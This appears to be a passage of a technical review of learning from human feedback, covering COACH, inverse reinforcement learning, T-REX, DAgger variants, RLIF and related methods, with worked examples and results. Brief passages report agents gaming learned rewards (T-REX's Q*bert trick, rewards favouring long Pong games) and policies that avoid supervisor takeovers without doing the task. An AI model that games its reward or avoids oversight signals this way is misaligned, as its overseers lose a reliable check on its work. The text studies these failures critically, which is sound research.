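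To teach the fifth behaviour, the teacher used lure training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the teacher used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. One +4 press then reinforced the whole sequence, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. This worked because the +4 button had its own trace with λ at 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to lose half its strength, so an action from two minutes earlier would have kept about 70% of its credit.

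### How praise made TAMER forget

TAMER, with the same features, learned only the first three behaviours. It tended to forget old lessons after new ones. In the back-and-forth task, training with the cylinder erased part of what the robot had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course on the way back. TAMER couldn't learn from the lure because its credit window covered less than a second.

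To show how this forgetting could happen, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a simple case. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The teacher first showed it the ball alone and used many rapid presses to reward it for staying still. These presses added up to a large signal. Next, the teacher showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to move forward. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The teacher rewarded this with a single press, but the robot then moved forward.

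TAMER's update causes this. Suppose the model predicts 3.2 for staying and 3.0 for moving forward when both objects are in view. A single press of praise for staying counts as 1, so the error is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for staying falls to 2.76, and moving forward now has the highest prediction. The praise lowered the prediction for staying because it was weaker than the model had predicted. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely.

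The example works only if several presses add up to a larger signal. If each press were treated as a separate +1, predictions would rarely rise much above 1, and a "right" would seldom lower them. TAMER's forgetting is therefore a smaller problem with strictly binary feedback than with signals of varying size.

The robot study is also weak evidence that COACH would work for ordinary teachers. The only teacher knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH and can impair TAMER's learning. The paper describes the results but doesn't count successes and failures over repeated trials. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the preferences for actions directly, so the study didn't test the exact rule given above.

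### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images. The extended method, Deep COACH, gets its features from an autoencoder, as Deep TAMER does. Its autoencoder is trained on 10,000 images from random play in the video game Minecraft, and the teacher's button presses train only two small layers on top of it.

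The agent stores each press and up to ten of the steps before it as a window, and keeps learning from random samples of these windows. Its policy may have changed since a window was recorded, so the agent multiplies each step's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time.

Another addition pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities for all actions. The agent always takes its most probable action, so if one action reached 99%, a teacher might have to press "wrong" many times before seeing any difference. Keeping the probabilities close lets a few presses change what the agent does. Arumugam and colleagues reasoned that teachers would otherwise get frustrated and give up.

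Two of the paper's authors trained agents on two tasks, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. The agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room in one task, and keep walking clockwise around the room's edge in the other. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback presses. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many presses before its behaviour changed. On the walking task it often stopped, and in some runs it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses, but it usually recovered after a few updates. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the teacher pressed.

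The teachers gave feedback less often as Deep COACH improved, and had almost stopped by the end of the patrol task. Advantage feedback should decline in this way, but these teachers knew the theory, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how other people would teach. The results also come from only five runs of the first task and three of the second.

Storing presses brings back part of the problem that COACH was meant to solve. Suppose the beginner rat received +4.25 for staying by the chain, when it did so 5% of the time. Halfway through training, it stays 80% of the time, so the correction multiplies the old praise by 16, even though the advantage of staying is now 0. Once the rat is an expert, it again stays only 5% of the time, so the old praise counts in full, although staying now deserves punishment. The correction adjusts only for how often the agent takes an action, even when the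 teacher would now judge that action differently. Deep COACH never discarded old windows in these experiments, so it may have succeeded partly because the sessions were short.

### Can teachers tell what the agent has learned?

A teacher would have to see the agent's policy to give true advantage feedback, but a person can only watch what the agent does. Deep COACH makes this harder by always taking the most probable action. The probability of a better action could rise from 5% to 45% without the teacher seeing any change.

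If a teacher overestimates the agent and is too strict by the same amount about every action in a state, the convergence condition still holds, because v(s) can be any number. A mistake about what the agent will do next is more serious, because it changes Q. For example, a teacher might praise a step towards a junction, wrongly believing that the agent knows which way to turn there.

People can believe that a robot is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in which the robot never learned. Scripted behaviour and gaze were enough to make the robot seem to be learning, and teachers responded by exaggerating their demonstrations or changing their timing. Conversely, a robot that learns at every step may seem not to be learning until the change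 is large enough to notice.

Teachers can improve with help. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle game. A language model analysed what the teachers said they were trying to do and gave them feedback on it. This feedback worked significantly better than telling teachers how the robot had performed or giving them no feedback, and it reduced their misconceptions about how the robot learned.

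*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the most direct test. In it, 280 people watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and named a better action wherever they disagreed with its choice. The system then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections. Over five rounds, most participants compared the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The experimenters had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

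When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who compared the old and new agents on the board they had just corrected chose the better one 42.0% of the time. People who compared them on a board chosen to bring out their differences did so 72.7% of the time. Many participants seem to have assumed that their feedback had helped. This was a reasonable guess, because 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across the boards in a group that saw no comparison. But it can lead teachers to miss harmful updates, which are the ones they most need to notice.

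COACH makes smaller changes than replacing the whole policy, and uses presses instead of corrections. It also needs the teacher to judge behaviour in the current state, which people did better. When an update had helped on the board they had corrected, people who saw that board again recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time. They had difficulty with boards they hadn't seen, where a COACH agent also relies on generalisation. Yet they agreed more strongly than the group shown more revealing boards that the comparison had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

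## Learning a reward from demonstrations

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task while the agent records the states and actions. This can convey more information than pressing "right" or "wrong" after each of the agent's moves. In Knox and Stone's frog experiment, the shortest route to the water took 19 moves. If the frog can move in four directions, each demonstrated move conveys up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the whole route up to 38 bits. Judging 19 moves right or wrong conveys at most 19 bits, and only if the two verdicts are equally likely every time. If the frog is a beginner that moves at random and is right one time in four, the total is about 15 bits.

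Presses also apply to whichever squares the beginner happens to visit, while a demonstration covers the squares on a good route. A demonstration can include actions the agent would never have tried, which would help a learner like TAMER that stops exploring once the teacher is satisfied. But the teacher must be able to perform the task, and the demonstration gives the frog no direct information about the ten squares off the route.

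### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy that predicts the teacher's action in each state. This is ordinary supervised learning, without reward or trial and error. But one mistake can take the agent to a state the teacher never visited, where its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* attributes the resulting build-up of errors to the agent's inability to recover from a mistake.

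Suppose a policy copied from demonstrations has a 0.1% chance of leaving the route at each step and never returns. On a 19-step route, it spends an average of 0.19 steps off the route. On a route ten times as long, it spends about 17, or roughly 90 times as many. The loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps at which the policy can go wrong and more steps remaining after it does.

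Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can do better than this. They trained policies with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a very low probability to something the teacher did. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, the reward lost by copying grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward also has a fixed limit, the lost reward doesn't grow with length at all. The proof assumes that the agent uses one policy throughout the task and that its model can represent the teacher's policy. In tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, copies did no worse on longer tasks.

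Continuous actions, such as how far to turn a robot's joint, can make copying much harder. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances. In their hardest test, applying no control eventually worked better than any learned policy. Errors don't always grow this fast, since the proof concerns worst cases and the walking robot also had continuous actions. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the errors, and teachers can help by correcting the agent during its own attempts.

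### A wall across the route

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward function that explains the teacher's behaviour. The agent then plans or learns with that reward, so it can choose actions the teacher never demonstrated.

On the same four-by-four board, the goal is in the top right corner. A teacher starts in the bottom left corner, walks along the bottom row and then goes up the right-hand column. Someone then puts a wall on the square just below the goal. An agent that copies the teacher walks to the square beneath the wall and keeps choosing "up" forever without moving.

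Now suppose the agent has inferred that each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that reaches the goal, which gives +1. From the square beneath the wall, it can go left, up, up and right for a total of −2. It takes this detour because no other route is better. To find the route, it needs a map that shows the wall or enough trial and error to discover it.

However, the demonstration also fits other rewards. For example, the four squares in the middle of the board might be muddy, and stepping on one might subtract 5 from the score. With or without the mud, the demonstrated route scores −4 and no other route scores higher. The difference between the two rewards matters only once the wall is there.

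| Inferred cost of a middle square | Short detour, 4 moves | Back around the edge, 10 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −8 |
| 5 | −10 | −8 |
| 3 (the average) | −6 | −8 |

An agent that has inferred a penalty of 5 goes back through the start. Many rewards can explain the same demonstration, which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified as a key problem. Even a reward of 0 everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes every action equally good. Adding the potential-based rewards described earlier also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a demonstration of that policy can't reveal them. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from worse ones.

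*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead averages the rewards that fit the demonstrations. On this board, an average penalty of 3 leads to the short detour. The detour loses 2 points if the middle is muddy, whereas wrongly going around the edge loses 6. But the average depends on how likely each reward seemed beforehand, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the most popular assumption about these likelihoods is biased.

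### Matching the teacher without finding the true reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as the teacher without identifying the teacher's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). For driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has hit another car. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that it collects on average:

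$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$$

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). If the agent's feature expectations equal the teacher's, the two earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm tries to close the gap between them:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
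3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose a teacher spends 70% of the time in the right lane and 30% off the road, while the agent's first policy always stays in the middle lane. A simpler version of the algorithm sets the weights equal to the gap between the teacher's and the agent's time in each place, here 0.7 for the right lane and 0.3 for off-road. The best policy for these weights always drives in the right lane. Using it on 70% of trips and the first policy on the rest shrinks the gap from 0.76 to 0.3. The remaining gap is all in off-road time, so the next policy always drives off-road, and mixing it in reduces the gap to 0.17.

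The agent could eventually match the teacher by driving in the right lane on seven trips out of ten and off the road on the other three. But if the teacher left the road only to avoid other cars, the agent would hit those cars on the seven trips when it stayed in the lane. A feature that counts collisions would show that the agent and the teacher drive differently. As with TAMER, the result depends heavily on whether the designer chose features that capture what the teacher cares about.

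The guarantee follows from one line of algebra. If the weights have a length of at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\le\varepsilon$$

where μ_E stands for the teacher's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm always stops, and calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate μ_E. The number depends on the number of features, k, and not on the number of states:

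$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerated loss of 10 points out of a possible 100, this gives about 100,000 demonstrations.

In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a board of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. The algorithm came close to the teacher's performance after only a few demonstrations. An agent that copied the teacher on familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. However, this comparison is only of the number of demonstrations, and the reward-learning agent could also plan with a complete map.

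For the driving test, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The car was faster than the rest of the traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash.

| Style | Time in collision, teacher | Time in collision, agent | Learned weight for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
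| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The weights are negative for the drivers who avoided cars, positive for those who aimed at them, and close to zero for the one who ignored them. The theory doesn't guarantee such sensible weights. Abbeel and Ng chose each final policy by inspecting the candidates, and they had no true reward to score it against. Still, from two minutes of driving, the agent learned preferences it could apply to traffic it hadn't seen.

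### Taxi drivers who don't take the best route

Real people don't always take the best route, and a mix of several policies is an awkward way to describe one person. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the teacher as someone who usually, but not always, prefers better paths. The probability of a path ζ is

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

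where f_ζ contains the path's feature totals, θ contains the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three routes have rewards of −10, −11 and −13, the model gives them probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. A driver who takes the second route is therefore only mild evidence against these weights. Among all the distributions that match the teacher's average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those the features express.

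To learn the weights, the algorithm compares the teachers' feature totals with those the model predicts. If drivers cover more miles on motorways than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight for motorways.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, which they described with only 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each.

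| How the model predicts the route | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Reward that separates real routes from alternatives by a margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Reward fitted to the choice at each junction | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The junction-based model did nearly as well as the maximum-entropy model, so most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning a reward at all. The maximum-entropy model's small extra gain was statistically significant, and part of it may come from giving equally good routes equal probability. If three routes are equally good but two begin on the same road, the junction model gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

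The result generalises, because the same 22 weights apply to any destination in the city. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later extended inverse reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of states and demonstrated trips, and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide.

### One environment is often not enough

Reward inference is less safe than the wall example suggests. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says it generalises better than copying, but that advantage depends on where the demonstrations come from. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the environment in which the teacher performed the task, so the ambiguity in the inferred reward matters again if that environment changes.

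One solution is to watch the same teacher in different environments. A teacher who crosses the middle of the board once the wall is up shows that the middle isn't muddy. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity if the teacher's choices are partly random in a known way.

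In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose the environment for each new demonstration. It picks the one where it would learn the most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. They tested this with a simulated teacher in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In the first, the environments were all about equally different, while in the second, some were much more alike than others.

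| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Infer reward, agent chooses among 10 environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infer reward, 10 environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy actions, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copy actions, varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward inferred from one environment transferred worse than a copy of the teacher's actions. Varying the environments made the biggest difference in the first column, where even copying improved greatly. In the second column, choosing the environments carefully mattered more. In a separate test with 100 mazes, an agent that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as an agent that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The agent that chose its mazes often picked ones with no route to any goal. If the teacher wanders aimlessly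 in such a maze, the agent can infer that no reachable square is worth more than the others.

These environments were tiny, the reward was linear, and the agent had an accurate measure of how random the teacher's choices were. The test supports using varied demonstrations but doesn't show how many a household robot would need.

### Learning from ranked failures

Most of these methods assume the teacher is at least fairly good and aim to match the teacher's performance, which limits them on tasks people can judge but can't do well. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* with T-REX, which learns from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

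T-REX looks for a reward function that explains the ranking. A neural network assigns a reward to each screen image, and the rewards in a demonstration add up to a predicted total. If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the model gives that ordering the probability

$$P(i\prec j)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}}$$

Training raises this probability for the correct orderings. If the network predicts a total reward of 2 for the worse demonstration and 3 for the better one, the probability is 73%. A reward of 0 everywhere gives only 50%, so the ranking rules out that useless explanation of the demonstrations. If the better demonstrations got further in a game, the network may learn to reward progress, including progress beyond what any demonstration achieved.

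For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. They cut these into thousands of pairs of short clips, learned a reward from the pairs, and trained a new agent on that reward. The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven games. The table shows five of the eight games, and its T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs.

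| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

The huge score in Q*bert is less impressive than it looks, because the learned reward predicted true scores poorly and the agent repeated a trick, making an enemy jump off the edge, that happened to earn points. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. In Hero, the agent scored nothing. Extrapolation can therefore produce an agent that performs much better than its teacher, or one whose behaviour has little to do with the task.

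With demonstrations from novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to rank the agents' demonstrations from video. The workers ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In simulated robot tasks, T-REX often worked about as well when the researchers assumed that a learning agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, so a teacher could supply useful data just by practising.

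### Demonstrations alongside a sparse task reward

If the task gives a reward, even rarely, the agent can use demonstrations to find it and then learn to outperform the teacher. Brown and colleagues describe a common approach, used by Taylor, Suay and Chernova in 2011 among others, in which the agent first learns a policy from imperfect demonstrations and then trains on the environment reward. The reward can correct the teacher's mistakes, but Brown and colleagues note that agents often still struggle to do much better than their teachers.

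Another approach is demonstration-based shaping. Suay and colleagues (2016) used inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function from demonstrations, then used that function as the potential in the shaping formula given earlier. This can guide the agent long before it first reaches the goal. For example, on the four-by-four board without the wall, the task might give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the potential rises from 0 to 5/6 along the six squares of the demonstrated route before the goal, and is 0 everywhere else, including at the goal, then with a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds between 0.08 and 0.15 to the reward for each step forward before the goal and subtracts between 0.17 and 0.23 for each step back along the route.

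With shaping of this form, a bad demonstration may slow the agent down by drawing it towards a poor route, but an agent that explores enough can still find a better one. An agent that copies the demonstrations, or that replaces the task's own reward with an inferred one, lacks this protection.

### Rewards written as code

A neural network can learn a reward that nobody knows how to interpret. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a large language model to write the reward as a short Python program. The language model receives states from successful demonstrations and from random behaviour, and proposes several programs. The system scores each program by how well it gives high rewards to the demonstration states and low rewards to the others. The language model then revises the better programs using the states they scored incorrectly.

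Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with GAIL, a method from 2016, in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks involving doors, keys and other objects. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the teacher's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the teacher's. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. A single agent trained on many tasks succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE's reward, 31% with GAIL's and 95% with the true but sparse task reward.

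The comparison overstates the advantage of code, because GRACE's programs read a list of the objects on the grid, while GAIL's network had to interpret images. The researchers also used only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration as an example of success. That removes much of the ambiguity about whether the task is to reach a goal or to follow a particular route, but it requires someone to know that the task ends when the agent succeeds.

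On eight of the nine individual tasks in the main results, agents trained on GRACE's reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. The exception was a task that Sapora and colleagues created so that the language model couldn't have seen it before. GRACE's agent succeeded on it 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the agent trained on the true reward. GRACE also did worse than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid, possibly because the language model had trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. The language model's prior knowledge seems to replace many demonstrations when the task involves familiar objects, but to help less when the states are hard to describe in words.

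Researchers have also begun to infer rewards for training language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to answer like an expert and a critic to tell the model's answers from the expert's, so the method doesn't need a program that checks whether answers are correct. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for individual reasoning steps from an expert's written reasoning. They wanted to address an old weakness of imitation, which is that a model trained only to copy examples can fail once its reasoning departs from them.

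## Takeovers by a human supervisor, and requests for help

A person supervising a robot or a self-driving car can often take the controls when something goes wrong. A takeover gives the agent two signals. The decision to step in is binary feedback, much like pressing "wrong", and what the person does next is a short demonstration of how to recover. That demonstration starts from a state the agent reached through its own mistakes, and ordinary demonstrations rarely include such states. Methods differ mainly in which signal they rely on.

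### Demonstrations that start from the agent's mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which stops an imitating policy's errors from building up by having the teacher label the states that the policy itself reaches. DAgger first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the policy, collects the teacher's choice of action for each state visited, adds these to the data and retrains on all of it.

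Suppose the resulting policy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states it visits. If each mistake adds at most u to the loss when the teacher handles everything afterwards, the policy's loss over a task of T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε. On a 190-step route with a 0.1% chance of error per step, if each error loses only three steps, the expected loss is at most 3 × 190 × 0.001 = 0.57 steps, compared with about 17 for the earlier policy that never returned to the route. The advantage disappears if mistakes can't be undone, because u can then be as large as T.

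DAgger is awkward for human teachers, who have to keep choosing actions while the agent has some or all of the control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer worse when a car doesn't respond properly to the wheel. In their human-gated version, the agent drives until the person takes over, and the person keeps full control until the car is safe again. The agent learns only from the person's actions during these recoveries.

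In a test on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained to copy human driving had one collision and left the road six times. This was too little driving for firm conclusions, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers, but only to estimate risk. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the system records how much they disagree whenever the person steps in. It averages the disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers and uses the result as a threshold for flagging risky states anywhere on the road. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in a state above the threshold as in one below it.

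*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the same method to a group of robots that share a policy. It filters the human actions to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements around each takeover. The policy still learns by copying the supervisor's actions, so poor corrections make it worse.

### The takeover as a penalty

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has recognised the danger, but an agent that copies the driver learns only to brake at the last moment. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses takeovers to define the reward. The last step before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that avoids takeovers.

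The penalty spreads backwards through the agent's value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps before the penalised one has a value of about −0.90 if it always leads to the takeover. The agent can therefore learn to slow down well before the driver had to brake. The person's correction doesn't have to be good, but they must be more likely to step in after bad actions than after good ones.

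Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors that had separate policies for judging and acting. In most conditions, the supervisor used a value function to compare its own action with the agent's, and if its own scored clearly higher, it took over with 95% probability. The table shows results for the weakest supervisors. The pen scores are success rates, and the others are percentages of a reference expert's score.

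| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger | Copying demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

HG-DAgger did worse than copying in all three tasks, evidently because it learned from the supervisor's bad corrections. RLIF did far better, but it had help from a small set of expert demonstrations and, at least in the walking task, from a supervisor with excellent judgement. When the experimenters instead used the judgement of an agent scoring about 10%, RLIF's walking score fell from 103 to 34.

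The theory shows the same dependence. Let π_exp be the policy the supervisor acts on and π_ref the one behind its judgement. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\min\{\text{loss of }\pi_{\text{ref}},\ \text{loss of }\pi_{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where δ is the size of mistake the supervisor tolerates and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the loss of π_exp. Good judgement can therefore make up for clumsy hands in RLIF, although with γ at 0.99 the second term is 100δε, so small tolerated mistakes can add up.

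With a human supervisor, a real robot arm took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg into a tight hole, and then succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

A policy can avoid takeovers without doing the task. For example, if a supervisor takes over only to prevent collisions, a car that never leaves the garage will never trigger a takeover. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF gets worse as takeovers become less informative. The paper proposes using takeovers to narrow down the acceptable policies, without assuming that they identify the best one.

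### Copying one correction to predicted states

If a supervisor steps in early enough, the agent never reaches the dangerous states ahead and gets no demonstrations there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with a system, PPL, that forecasts where the agent will be over the next ten steps, or one second of driving, if it keeps repeating its current action. The supervisor sees this path on a screen and takes over if it leads to trouble.

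Suppose a car is heading straight for a parked truck and the person steers left. PPL records that steering left is better than going straight in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. L was 4 in the driving task, so each human action produces five comparisons, and a one-second takeover produces 50. In each state s, training raises the quantity

$$\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s)^\beta}{\pi(a_h\mid s)^\beta+\pi(a_n\mid s)^\beta}$$

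where a_h is the person's action, a_n is the agent's, and β is a constant set to 0.1. This has the same form as T-REX's formula for comparing two demonstrations. PPL also copies the person's actions in the states where they actually occurred.

The assumption is that the same correction would still be better a few steps later. This is plausible for 0.4 seconds, but a gentle turn that avoids the truck now may not be enough when the car is much closer. A larger L covers more of the states the agent would visit but makes the copied corrections less accurate, and Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's loss that reflects this trade-off. In driving, success was highest at L = 4 and eventually fell as L increased.

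Five students with driving licences supervised agents in a simulator with heavy traffic. Each agent trained for 10,000 steps, including the steps when a student was in control, and then drove alone on new roads. PPL's training took 12 minutes.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
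| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| Copying 20,000 human steps | 20,000 | 0% |

Proxy Value Propagation learns values that discourage behaviour leading to takeovers. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression. It reported that people tend to take over at the bottlenecks of a task and hand back control once they are through, so the method gives the human's actions during takeovers extra weight in imitation learning. The two DAgger variants let the agent request help, as discussed below.

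When a trained program replaced the students, PPL succeeded 80% of the time after 6,000 steps, while the best other method reached 56% after 10,000. The program applied the same takeover rule for every method, so at least part of PPL's lead must come from better use of each takeover. On a simulated nut-assembly task with L = 6, PPL succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 35% for the best other method and 60% for the program that supervised it.

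A further test with the program as supervisor shows why PPL uses comparisons. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% without the comparisons and 36% when the agent instead copied the corrections in the predicted states as if they were demonstrations. Steering left may be better than driving into a truck without being the best action in that state, and a comparison requires only that it be better.

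PPL needs to predict the near future, but a rough prediction may be enough. With a simple physics model that treated all other vehicles as stationary, it reached a 78% success rate, almost as high as with the full simulator. However, all the experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the supervisor's corrections are the best available.

### What people do when they take over

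Real corrections can be much worse than that. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people experienced in remote control supervise simulated robot arms on three tasks, and recorded about 200,000 steps. The study used a separately trained agent's value estimates to measure how each action affected the time needed to finish the task.

After a takeover action, the estimated time to the goal averaged 3.16 times the estimate for the best action, compared with 1.91 times in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing than it was before. The estimates may be less accurate in the awkward positions where people tend to step in, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on treating takeovers as expert demonstrations.

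The timing of takeovers also differed from what RLIF's simulations assumed. The value of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not someone took over. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the progress model were real, so it leaves much of people's timing unexplained.

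### A bonus that mustn't spread backwards

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that corrections are useful mainly as suggestions about what to try. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, learns from a task reward for success and adds a small bonus to every step under human control. It also gives a low weight to copying the person's actions. They assume that people lead the robot towards promising behaviour, even if clumsily, and that the task reward will eventually correct their mistakes.

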